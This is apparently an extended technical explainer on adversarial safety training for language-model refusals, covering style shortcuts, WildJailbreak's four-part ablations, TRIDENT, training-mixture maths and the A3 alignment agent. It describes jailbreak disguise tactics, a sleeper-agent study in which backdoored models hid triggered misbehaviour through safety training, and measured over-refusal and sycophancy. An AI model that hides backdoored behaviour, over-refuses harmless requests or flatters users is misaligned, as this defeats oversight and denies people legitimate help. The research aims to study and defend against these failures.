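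The Redwood team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim. It suspected that much of the apparent gain came from a form of the style shortcut, in which the classifier recognised telltale signs of the attacks and gave text with those signs higher scores, without becoming more robust elsewhere. In a follow-up check with the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, the classifier passed more than 99% of held-out rewrites as harmless, so it had certainly not learned that rewritten text means injury. But at a threshold of 0.2%, a rise in the score from 0.1% to 0.3% is enough to block a passage, so even slightly higher scores for rewritten text could have doubled the contractors' work.

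The training mixture also gave the classifier only a moderate reason to rely on style. Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set at 166,210 passages, replacing ordinary passages with adversarial ones until these made up about 11% of the set. About a third of the adversarial passages contained an injury, compared with a tenth of the ordinary ones, so adversarial style made an injury more likely but far from certain. Style would be a more reliable signal in a safety training set where every attack calls for a refusal. Labellers judged 16% of the 1,584 rewrites in the final test set, or about 250, to be harmless, which allows a sharper test. If the adversarially trained classifier rejected more of these than the original classifier did, but the same share of ordinary harmless passages, that would suggest it was reacting to adversarial style.

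In the paper, attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures predated adversarial training. The training had left some weaknesses unfixed, but it had apparently not created many new ones.

The team's remedy for classifiers that rely on telltale signs of an attack was to retrain far more often. Once a classifier blocks everything that looks adversarial, only attacks that look like ordinary text get through, and training on these should improve the classifier on ordinary text as well. This works only if attackers can keep finding new ways past the classifier. Some of the team's contractors had found simple tactics and applied them over and over. Automatic search had a different problem. A member of the team later recalled that with a small story-writing model and a badly tuned threshold, the search often fooled both models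 at once, returning strings of seemingly random words that the writing model rated as probable and the classifier rated as harmless. Such strings can lower a score without resembling any failure that would occur in use, so the team wanted adversarial prompts to be as realistic as possible.

### Training against a planted trigger

Redwood's suspicion was about a classifier becoming wary of attacks, but a language model might instead learn to behave well during attacks and badly at other times. Hubinger and colleagues tested an extreme case of this in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models they deliberately trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to misbehave. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases,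 adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

The same logic applies here as with the two rules for refusal. Suppose the people attacking such a model don't know the trigger, but find other prompts that happen to set off the bad behaviour. Training then penalises misbehaviour on those prompts. "Never misbehave" and "misbehave only on the exact trigger" both fit the training data, and a model that already has the trigger needs only a small adjustment to learn the second rule.

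The experiment shows that when a model already distinguishes between situations, training on attacks can sharpen the distinction. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment can't show how often models learn such a rule on their own, or whether adversarial training would create one in a model that had none. Those questions are left to work on models closer to real products, such as Anthropic's training on honeypots.

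### Refusal by harm and by wording in current models

More recent studies measure how much refusals depend on harm and how much on surface features. Most test finished models whose full training data isn't public, so they can detect that refusals depend on style but can't attribute this to adversarial training.

The measurement in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) comes closest to the four-way comparison of harm and style, although "style" there means alarming vocabulary and not role play or false context. The researchers fixed the design in advance and varied harm and the density of alarming words independently. One model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless prompts that contained them. Since the model was already at 100% on harmful prompts, any effect of wording there would have been invisible.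 A model that refuses less often gave a clearer picture:

| Prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 66% |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 59% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 12% |

Harm raised the refusal rate by 54 points among prompts with alarming words, while alarming words raised it by 7 points among harmful prompts. In a logistic regression, the same kind of model as in the two-feature example, harm had a weight of 2.83 and alarming words 0.55, so harm multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 17 and alarming words by about 1.7. This is good evidence against the idea that chat models refuse mainly because of scary words. The 59% in the Qwen model is just as clearly a response to wording. Both results can hold because a model can have a sound concept of harm and still give extra weight to vocabulary, which causes problems mostly on harmless prompts.

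Larger models may rely less on particular words, at least for some harmful requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced words in harmful prompts that Qwen3.5 models had refused. The substitutions lowered the refusal rate by 15.7 percentage points in the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and by 7.6 in the largest (27 billion). On the contrast prompts from XSTest, the effect did not shrink with model size. It was 16.4 points in the smallest model and 24.2 in the largest, with wide margins of error.

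When the model stopped refusing a request after words were substituted, it usually did not give a harmful answer instead. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful responses rose by only 0.4 points after substitution. The new answers may have been cautious without explicitly refusing, or the new words may have made the requests milder. Either way, counting only refusals would exaggerate how much safety depended on the original words.

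A test of irrelevant features is cleaner when the wording of the request stays the same. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) sent Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 three kinds of harmless prompts, 100 of each, with and without a blank image attached. The neutral prompts were everyday instructions, the topic-matched prompts covered the same topics as a set of harmful requests, and the borderline prompts sounded toxic but weren't.

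| Harmless prompts | Refused, text only | Refused, blank image added | Expected from a fixed shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Topic-matched | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Borderline | 12% | 63% | 63% |

A blank image can't make a request more harmful, so the extra refusals must be a response to the prompt's form. The last column is a check, not taken from the paper, of whether the two-feature model could produce them. In that model, style adds a fixed amount to the score. The amount that raises refusals of borderline prompts from 12% to 63% would also raise refusals of neutral prompts from 2% to about 20%, but the neutral rate didn't change. The image seems to matter only when the topic is already sensitive, so a test of style that used only neutral prompts would have missed the problem.

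The result shows that refusal depends on an irrelevant feature, but not where that dependence came from. Training on attacks that hide harmful text in images could have taught the model to distrust images, but so could a general difference between its safety training for text and for pictures. Part of the refusal could also come from the systems Anthropic uses to serve the model.

*DeflectBench* (2026) reports an even stronger effect of form, but the result is harder to interpret. The benchmark tests how four models respond to requests for fallacious arguments about 80 claims, under seven framings. Averaged over models and prompts, the refusal rate for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. The framing made a much larger difference. All four models almost never refused when the prompt presented the task as coaching, while political and manipulative framings triggered refusals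 in two of them. *DeflectBench* concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request rather than the content of the claim.

That conclusion assumes that framing is superficial, which is doubtful here. A fallacy written to teach people to spot fallacies serves a different purpose from one written to manipulate voters, and the models' answers reflected this. Under the coaching framing, the models labeled between 89.2% and 99.1% of their fallacies as fallacies. A model that responds to the stated purpose of a request may be judging harm sensibly, but it may also be easy to deceive, since anyone can claim to be a coach. The same doubt applies to many disguised prompts. Role play sometimes changes only how a request is presented, but it can also change what the answer would be used for, and then a difference in refusal rates no longer measures the effect of style alone.

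### Tracing the dependence to training

Researchers can link a model's reliance on style to its safety training only if they control that training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* does this and examines what a model learns from the harmless parts of harmful examples. The researchers removed the harmful cues from harmful training queries, which left harmless requests in similar wording. One was about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". After safety fine-tuning, the models often refused these requests. The researchers then rephrased them in three steps, each less like the original training query, and refusals fell as the resemblance weakened.

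All of the rephrased requests were harmless, so harm can't explain the decline. The models had learned to refuse partly in response to wording that accompanied harm in the training data. This shows in a chat model the mechanism behind the style shortcut, though with everyday wording instead of attack framing. If a phrase about filing cabinets can become a cue for refusal, a role-play opening that appears in hundreds of harmful examples probably can too.

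The answers in the training data also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* compared safety training on answers that opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason with training on answers that gave only the reason. A third version kept the opening refusal but varied it across 15 phrasings. Models complied with more harmless prompts that sounded harmful when the refusal was varied, and with even more when it was removed. A stock refusal fits any harmful prompt, so a model can learn when to produce one without using much of what the prompt asks. To give a reason, the model has to say what is wrong with the particular request. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment measured compliance, not what the model used to decide.

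*CHASE* (2026) uses adversarial training in which an attacker language model learns, through reinforcement learning, to rewrite harmful requests without starting from templates. A second model trains to withstand the rewritten requests. *CHASE* reports that this training protects against other attack methods better than training on fixed templates does, and attributes the advantage to the attacker having discovered framings that many jailbreaks share.

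The trained model also refuses some harmless requests. It answers factual questions and requests for definitions, but it over-refuses fictional scenarios, role play and safe requests set in games or stories, which are the most common framings in jailbreaks. *CHASE* describes this as a heuristic the model learned from the adversarial data and treats this drawback as part of the model's strength.

Of these experiments, *CHASE* matches the predicted shortcut most closely. General caution would have raised refusals everywhere, including on definitions. The pattern in *CHASE* also agrees with the results of Gupta and colleagues. The same tendency to refuse fiction and role play could explain much of the model's resistance to other attack methods, so that resistance is weak evidence that the model learned a broader concept of harm.

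There is much less evidence for the opposite error, in which a model answers a harmful request because it is plainly worded. Gupta and colleagues found no sign of it, but their model had already learned to refuse plain harmful requests. A harder test would be to train a model only on disguised requests of a harmful kind that it doesn't yet refuse. The ablations on WildJailbreak, which remove one kind of prompt at a time from the training set, come closer to that test.

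## Combining plain and disguised, harmful and harmless prompts

A rule that depends only on whether a prompt is harmful and whether it is disguised specifies refusing or answering for each of four kinds of prompt, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Each kind of prompt in the training set halves the number of rules that fit. A training set of disguised harmful prompts and plain harmless ones therefore leaves four, including "refuse what is harmful" and "refuse what looks like an attack." Training on all four kinds is needed to leave only one.

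### What each kind of prompt rules out

The four rules that fit this training set differ only on the other two kinds of prompt. Bold marks their errors.

| Rule | Disguised harmful | Plain harmless | Plain harmful | Disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | refuse | answer | refuse | answer |
| Refuse if disguised | refuse | answer | **answer** | **refuse** |
| Refuse if harmful and disguised | refuse | answer | **answer** | answer |
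| Refuse if harmful or disguised | refuse | answer | refuse | **refuse** |

A model that refused only prompts that were both harmful and disguised would respond correctly to every role play, but it would write the fake doctor's note when asked directly. Training penalises this rule only on plain harmful examples. A model that refused any prompt that was harmful or disguised would never write the fake note, but it would also refuse to help with the leave request inside a role play, so training penalises it only on disguised harmless examples. Either kind of example is enough to rule out "refuse if disguised". Adding more everyday harmless prompts doesn't rule out any of the four rules.

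In the two-feature model, three kinds of prompt could be enough. Its score *z* adds a part for harm to a part for style, so

$$z_{\text{disguised harmless}} = z_{\text{disguised harmful}} + z_{\text{plain harmless}} - z_{\text{plain harmful}}$$

If training brings the three scores on the right to +*m*, −*m* and +*m*, the score on the left is −*m*, and the model answers disguised harmless prompts without having trained on any. But this depends on the three scores being about equally far from zero. If disguised harmful prompts score much higher than plain harmful ones, the score on the left can be positive, and the model refuses disguised harmless prompts. The result also assumes that the model adds the effects of harm and style, which a large network may not do.

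### Building the four parts of WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak has about 262,000 prompts with answers. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes how the researchers made each part.

| Part | Size | Source of the prompts | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Refusals by GPT-3.5 |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Answers by GPT-3.5 |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | Rewrites of the plain harmful prompts | The refusals of the plain originals |
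| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | Rewrites of the plain harmless prompts | Answers by GPT-3.5 to the disguised prompts |

GPT-4 generated the plain harmful prompts from 13 categories of risk, with five hand-collected examples of each. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any prompts that their own classifier labeled harmless. They told GPT-3.5 to make its refusals as helpful as possible, for instance by suggesting a legitimate way to reach the user's goal.

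The plain harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Some borrow the vocabulary of unsafe requests, such as a question about exterminating pests, and follow the categories of XSTest. Others raise a sensitive subject for a good reason, such as how to avoid dealing in stolen art by accident. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* provides some evidence for choosing prompts this similar to harmful ones. It compared harmless queries that its models refused with ones they accepted, and found that the refused queries were closer, in the models' internal states, to the harmless wording left over from harmful training prompts. Everyday prompts, such as requests for recipes or routine emails, are probably too far from that wording to correct these mistaken refusals.

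To make the disguises, the researchers collected about 105,000 examples of jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and grouped them into 5,688 clusters. They drew two to seven tactics at a time from the 500 most common clusters and had GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, rewrite a plain prompt using them. Filters discarded harmful prompts that had drifted off topic or were no longer risky, and harmless prompts that had become risky. The researchers used the same tactics in harmful and harmless prompts, so a tactic's presence should be a poor guide to whether to refuse.

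WildJailbreak pairs each disguised harmful prompt with the refusal GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain version, so the target answer addresses the request and ignores the framing. Reusing these refusals also avoided relying on GPT-3.5 to refuse the disguised prompts, which it often fails to do. Three versions of it complied with between 43.9% and 61.2% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set. The sample refusals open with stock apologies, which *Refuse without Refusal* linked to over-refusal, but the rest of each refusal is specific to the request, which may limit this effect.

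### Training with parts left out

The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, on about 300,000 ordinary instruction examples with refusals removed. They added 50,000 examples from each part of WildJailbreak, or from each of only some parts.

The first three result columns give attack success rates, and the last two give refusal rates, all in percent. The plain harmful requests come from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and the plain harmless ones come from XSTest. The "other jailbreaks" combine HarmBench requests with user-written templates for a family of jailbreaks called Do Anything Now.

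| WildJailbreak parts in training | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Other jailbreaks | Plain harmless | Disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Plain and disguised harmful | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Plain harmful | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
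| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| All four | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |

The model trained only on disguised harmful prompts shows the style shortcut on both harmful and harmless prompts. Before safety training, disguised harmful requests succeeded more often than plain ones (71.0% against 59.1%). Afterwards, plain requests succeeded 32.1% of the time and disguised ones only 1.0%. The researchers made the disguised test prompts from HarmBench's plain requests, so differences in what the prompts ask for are unlikely to explain the gap. They also kept only disguised prompts that had fooled at least one of several weaker models, which should have made those prompts harder to resist. The same model refused 54.8% of disguised harmless prompts but only 7.2% of plain harmless ones.

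The model had still learned something about harm, since its compliance with plain harmful requests fell by almost half. Its refusals followed a mixture of the two rules.

Adding disguised harmless prompts cut refusals of such prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%. It also lowered the success rate of the other jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%, although the added examples contained nothing to refuse. Without these examples, the model could do well in training by recognising WildJailbreak's disguises, which helps little against jailbreaks written in another way. Once those disguises also appeared on harmless prompts, it had to rely more on the request itself.

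A larger training set is an unlikely explanation. In a separate series of runs, training on about 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and as many disguised harmless ones brought the success rate of the other jailbreaks to 26.3%. That is much lower than the 44.3% from 50,000 disguised harmful prompts alone, though those runs used half as many ordinary examples.

Training on disguised harmless prompts only partly solved the problem with plain harmful requests, which still succeeded 20.8% of the time. The rule "refuse if harmful and disguised" fits that training set perfectly, and the model partly followed it. When the training set included all four types of prompt, the rate was 3.1%.

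A model trained on both plain and disguised harmful prompts still refused 54.4% of disguised harmless prompts. The ordinary instruction data already contained plain harmless prompts, so the model had trained on three of the four kinds but did not generalize correctly to the fourth. This problem would have been hard to detect with XSTest, where the model refused only 10.0% of the safe questions.

Other results measure over-refusal but don't test for the style shortcut, because they come from questions without disguises. Adding plain harmless prompts to plain harmful ones lowered refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 10.4% to 6.4%, a drop of 10 questions out of 250. Refusals of its unsafe questions also fell, from 90.5% to 83.5%, so the model may simply have become less cautious.

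Models trained only on plain prompts failed instead on disguised requests, where attack success rates stayed above 57%. Adversarial training is meant to fix this mismatched generalisation.

*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that all four parts are necessary. The evidence is good for the plain harmful, disguised harmful, and disguised harmless prompts. It is weaker for the specially written plain harmless prompts, because no run left out only those and the ordinary data also contained plain harmless prompts.

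The gains came with little loss in general ability. The model trained on all four parts scored 49.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 49.5% for the model trained without safety data. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, was 74.6% compared with 75.9%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 33.0% compared with 35.0%.

### The amount of safety data

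Leaving out a part also made the safety data smaller, so some differences between the runs could be due to the amount of data. The researchers controlled for this in the separate series, which used 150,000 ordinary examples and between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples. They drew the safety examples evenly from all four parts, from the two disguised parts or from the two plain ones.

| Safety examples | Parts | Plain harmful: attack success | Disguised harmful: attack success | Disguised harmless: refused |
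|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | Disguised | 32.1% | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | Plain | 7.5% | 64.0% | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | All four | 6.9% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 60,000 | Disguised | 15.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | Plain | 0.6% | 57.0% | 0.8% |
| 60,000 | All four | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

The smallest four-part set had only about 500 plain harmful prompts, but the model trained on it complied with 6.9% of plain harmful requests, compared with 15.7% for the model trained on 60,000 disguised examples. This suggests that the kind of example mattered more than the number. Larger disguised sets did reduce compliance with plain harmful requests, so the model was slowly learning something about harm from them.

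Small differences in these results are unreliable. With all four parts, attack success on plain requests was 2.5% at 30,000 safety examples and 4.4% at 40,000, a difference of three requests out of 159.

Adding more safety data can also achieve very little if the data is unsuitable. The researchers trained a model on a combination of older public datasets, and it still complied with 66.0% of plain harmful requests and 67.7% of disguised ones. They suspect the problem was the answers in those datasets, which are marked as better or worse than one another. The better answer may still be a poor one to imitate.

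### Variety of topic and variety of style

Disguised prompts can vary in what they ask for or in how they ask for it, and WildJailbreak's ablations do not separate the two. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested each separately. They had an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model write harmful requests in 14 categories, using invented personas. They used six rewriting methods to disguise requests and GPT-4o-mini to write the safe responses. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different selections of this data. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the answer the highest of five scores for harm.

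One experiment tested the effect of topic variety by comparing a model trained only on violent and non-violent crimes with one trained on all 14 categories of harm, using requests of similar length. The model trained on two categories was somewhat safer on those two and less safe on the other 12. Both models were safer than one with no such training, so part of what a model learns about one kind of harm carries over to others.

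To test variety of style, Wu and colleagues kept the requests the same and changed the disguises. Training on a single rewriting method cut the success rate of attacks that used the same method from 41% to 12%. It did not help against a method absent from training, where the success rate was 44% before and 49% after. Training on a mixture of all six methods lowered the two rates to 3% and 9%, but the mixture included both tested methods. On two outside collections of jailbreaks, the success rates were 49% and 45% without training, at best 26% and 24% after training on a single method, and 20% and 19% after training on the mixture. Variety of style therefore also helped against unfamiliar disguises, but much less than against those included in training.

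A model needs variety in both disguises and categories of harm, since seeing more disguises does not teach it about a category that is missing from its training. But neither kind of variety stops the model from associating disguise with refusal, because every prompt in these training sets was harmful. The safety tests also contained only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would have passed. In a separate check, training did not reduce helpfulness, but the untrained model had little to lose because it often gave irrelevant answers or repeated the question.

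Wu and colleagues also report an attack success rate 20% lower than that of a model trained on WildJailbreak. They took only 3,000 harmful prompts from that dataset and generated new answers to them, so this comparison does not test the four-part mixture.

### Wrong labels

A disguised prompt that is meant to be harmless helps only if it is harmless, and the disguise makes that hard to judge. The classifier that filtered WildJailbreak agreed with human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of disguised ones.

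*Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared new human judgements with the labels in WildGuardMix, a related dataset from the same developers. It reports that, among prompts labelled safe, annotators judged 18.7% of the disguised ones and 7.0% of the plain ones to be harmful. The paper's overall figures for agreement and disagreement add up to 100% of all prompts, so the 18.7% may be a share of all disguised prompts, in which case the rate among those labelled safe would be higher.

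Such mistakes teach a model to comply with disguised harmful requests. Suppose 10% of the 50,000 disguised harmless prompts in the four-part mixture were really harmful. The model would then train on 5,000 disguised harmful prompts with answers and 50,000 with refusals. If it could not tell the two groups apart, it would fit the data best by refusing about 91% of disguised harmful requests. The attack success rate of 1.7% suggests either that the mistakes were rarer than this or that the mislabelled prompts were mild enough for the model to distinguish them from the ones it was trained to refuse.

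The opposite mistake, pairing a disguised but harmless prompt with a refusal, strengthens the style shortcut because it teaches the model to treat the disguise as a reason to refuse. This can happen when rewriting a harmful prompt to disguise it also removes the harm. In one sample attack in *WildTeaming at Scale*, a request for a script that corrupts a hard drive became a request for a story about mischievous creatures living in an old computer, which a model could write without giving anyone a working script.

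Wrong labels also affect how to interpret test results. Gupta and colleagues used WildGuardMix to measure the rise in refusals of disguised harmless prompts. Label errors cannot explain the rise, because the prompts were the same before and after training, but some refusals may have been correct responses to mislabeled harmful prompts. The labels in WildJailbreak's own test are more trustworthy, because its researchers report that at least three annotators judged each disguised harmless prompt to be harmless.

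### Styles that come from the generator

Even with correct labels, a generated dataset can introduce a new shortcut. *WildTeaming at Scale* acknowledges that its prompts may reflect the styles of the models that wrote them and the filters that selected them. Its counts of common three-word phrases show that this happened. "How can I" appears 7,466 times in the plain harmless prompts and at most 415 times in the equally large set of plain harmful ones. "Provide me with" appears 1,900 times in the harmful set and at most 478 times in the harmless one. The harmless prompts tend to be questions and the harmful ones tend to be commands, so a model could partly separate them by grammar.

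The ordinary instruction data should weaken this cue, since it presumably contains many demands that the model learns to fulfil. The model trained on all four parts also refused 86.5% of XSTest's unsafe contrast prompts, compared with 79.5% for the model without safety data, so it had not learned to answer anything phrased as a question.

The disguised harmful and harmless prompts are more alike in style, but not identical. "I want you" appears about 11 times per 100 harmful prompts and 4 times per 100 harmless ones. "Imagine you are" is more common in harmless prompts, appearing about 15 times per 100, compared with 8 per 100 harmful ones. Applying the same tactics to both kinds greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the information a disguise gives about whether a prompt is harmful.

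A model can also use a prompt's length to guess its label. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that in WildJailbreak's test sets, disguised harmless prompts average 191 tokens and disguised harmful ones 142. This is probably because the researchers used one to five tactics for each harmful test prompt, but followed the training procedure for the harmless ones and used two to seven. If so, the training data may not have the same gap, but training on the test sets would give a model an easy cue.

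Such cues are hard to notice when the test prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal states. A probe on the Gemma 3 4B model, trained with one dataset of malicious prompts, was 98.8% accurate on prompts from the same source, but only 7.5% accurate on HarmBench's harmful prompts and 11.9% on those from another collection, AdvBench. A probe is much simpler than a fine-tuned chat model, so these figures do not predict how a chat model would do. But WildJailbreak's test prompts also come from nearly the same procedure as its training prompts, although the researchers varied some common openings. The model trained on all four parts complied with 1.7% of the disguised harmful prompts in that test, but with 14.0% of the jailbreaks built from users' own templates.

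## Choosing the proportions and finding ordinary-looking examples

The WildJailbreak experiments compared training data containing equal amounts of each kind of prompt with data that left a kind out, so they don't show how small a kind's share can be before it stops helping. Developers who search a finished chat model for failures rarely have equal amounts of each kind.

### The training loss as a weighted sum

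The proportions enter training as weights on the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_D\,\mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \lambda_P\,\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_G(\theta), \qquad \lambda_D + \lambda_P + \lambda_G = 1$$

Here *L_D* is the average loss on disguised prompts, and *L_P* is the average loss on plain prompts written for safety training. Both sets of prompts include harmful and harmless requests. *L_G* is the average loss on general data, meaning ordinary instructions and answers with no safety purpose. A developer can raise the weight on one kind of data by drawing more examples of it or by multiplying the loss on each example.

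A category's share of the examples can differ from its influence on training, because the SFT loss adds up over the tokens of each answer and long answers therefore count for more. If half the examples are refusals of 40 tokens and half are answers of 400, the refusals supply only about 9% of the tokens the model learns from.

### How many exceptions the two-feature model needs

In the two-feature model, the extreme training set contained no plain harmful prompts and no disguised harmless ones. We call both kinds exceptions, because their style suggests the wrong response. Now let *m* be the fraction of harmful prompts that are plain, and also the fraction of harmless prompts that are disguised.

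At the start, the model gives every prompt a 50% chance of refusal, so every example produces an error of the same size. All the examples push the weight on harm up. The usual examples also push the weight on style up, while the exceptions push it down. After one small step, the weights on harm and style are in the ratio 1 to *a*(1 − 2*m*), and a plain harmful prompt gets a score proportional to

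$$1 - a^2(1 - 2m)$$

The model leans towards refusing only if this is positive, which requires *m* to exceed ½(1 − 1/*a*²).

| Strength of style, *a* | Share of exceptions needed after one step |
|---|---|
| 1 | any above 0% |
| 1.2 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 44% |

Long training removes this threshold, so any positive share of exceptions is enough. Harm predicts the right answer on every example, so a model that relies on harm alone can fit the whole set. Once the model handles the usual examples well, most of the remaining error comes from the exceptions, and correcting it lowers the weight on style again. Gradient descent on data like this tends towards the boundary with the widest margin on both sides, which here gives style no weight.

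But this can take a long time. With *a* = 2 and 10% exceptions, solving the equations numerically shows that the chance of refusing a plain harmful prompt falls from 50% to about 33% before it starts to rise. It takes about four times as long to get back to 50%, and more than twenty times as long to reach 90%. At the low point, the model already gives the right answer on the other 90% of the training set, with about 88% confidence, so a developer watching average accuracy might well stop training there.

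This suggests that proportions matter most in short fine-tunes, which are the usual way to patch a finished model. A developer with few exceptions can compensate by weighting them more heavily. If they make up 100 of every 1,000 safety prompts, counting each one 5.4 times raises their weighted share from 10% to 37.5%. But a real network may memorise a hundred heavily weighted prompts instead of changing how it treats the rest, a risk the toy model can't show.

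The thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on *a*, which nobody has measured for a chat model, and they assume that training starts from zero. But a chat model that already refuses plain harmful requests has a head start on half of the exceptions.

### General data as protection against forgetting

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of prompts can damage abilities that the set doesn't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The standard protection is to mix in general data. But general prompts are nearly all plain and harmless, so they also give the model more evidence that it should answer plain prompts.

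The two-feature model can quantify this if it includes the constant term for general caution. Suppose general data makes up a share *g* of the training set, and the rest is split evenly among the four kinds of safety prompt. After one training step from zero, the score of a plain harmful prompt is proportional to 1 − *g*(1 + *a*²). With *a* = 2, the score has the wrong sign when general data exceeds 20% of the set, even though the safety data is balanced.

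Letting the model write the answers to the general prompts itself avoids most of this problem. If π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and the answers are samples from it, the loss on a general prompt *x* is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy *H* is fixed by the original model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old ones. It starts at zero, its minimum, so at first the general examples don't change the model on average, and so don't teach it to rely on style. They start to change it only when its behaviour on general prompts drifts. Answers from another source would also teach the model that source's habits.

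### A3: adjusting the mixture automatically

In work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built *A3* (Automated Alignment Agent), a system that chooses the mixture by trial and error. It starts from a single example of a model misbehaving and produces a dataset and a fine-tuned model.

A language model first turns the example into a hypothesis about why the prompt worked. Each hypothesis describes a category of prompts by structure or topic, and each new hypothesis differs from an earlier one by at most two changes. For every hypothesis, the system writes 20 harmful prompts, then makes 20 harmless counterparts by replacing the harmful parts. For "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one message, the counterparts keep the tricks but ask for something safe.

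Before proposing a new hypothesis, the agent sees how often the target model failed on each earlier hypothesis's harmful prompts and how often the model was overly defensive on the harmless ones. An ordinary search for jailbreaks would look only at the failures. For each type of misbehaviour, ten rounds produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses, with a total of 1,000 to 1,200 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones.

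Training prompts make up 70% of the data and validation prompts 20%, and both come from the same hypotheses. The remaining 10% are test prompts, from hypotheses that the system keeps out of training because they are unusually complicated or different from the others. A model that had merely memorised the training styles should do worse on these held-out styles.

A second agent then fine-tunes the target model up to 30 times. Before each attempt, it reviews all earlier results and adjusts the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the share of general data and the weight of each hypothesis. The general data consists of prompts from DOLCI, a public dataset, and answers that the target model writes before fine-tuning begins. The aim is a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most one point on capability tests, with as little over-refusal as possible.

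Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with fixed mixtures of 15% general data and 85% generated prompts. Harmful prompts made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the generated part. They report that A3 outperformed these mixtures. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the fixed mixtures all used the same hand-tuned training settings, while A3 could change its settings at every attempt.

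Another baseline resembles standard adversarial training more closely. It generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers from the model, and trained on those prompts with corrected answers. On nesting jailbreaks, it left a failure rate of 19% and an over-refusal rate of 8.3% on the validation set, compared with 12.7% and 0.9% on held-out hypotheses. Neither failure rate met the 5% target. The held-out prompts were easier than the familiar ones here, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of generalisation than it was meant to be. The held-out set is also small. At 10% of the hypotheses, it would contain 100 to 120 harmful prompts, and an over-refusal rate of 0.9% would mean that the model refused a single harmless prompt.

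A3's fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, on 5.3% of held-out prompts. When the user was right, it wrongly refused to change its answer on 1.1% of prompts. These harmless prompts matter because a model could score perfectly on the others by never changing its answer. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 68% to 42%, still far above the 5.3% on A3's own held-out styles. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only slightly, from 52.9% to 52.4%.

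A3 had no such outside test for jailbreaks. Its design also doesn't guarantee that the data will include plain harmful requests, because every hypothesis is derived from an attack through small changes. Its jailbreak mixture is probably closest to the WildJailbreak run with both kinds of disguised prompt, which only partly solved the problem with plain harmful requests. The problem is likely smaller for A3 because Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct was already safety-trained, but the three published metrics would not show it.

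### The Llama case

Zhang and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, but the proportions that suited Qwen did not work. Applying the fixed recipe with Qwen's training settings cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. The test offers up to ten choices per question, so 12% is close to the score from random guessing.

The agent responded by giving 85% of the training budget to general data and 15% to sycophancy data. That avoided the collapse, but failures fell by only a little over two percentage points, and wrong refusals to concede fell by about six. The collapse shows that a mixture tuned on one model can be useless for another of about the same size. It doesn't prove that 15% general data was too little for Llama, because the learning rate and other settings also came from Qwen.

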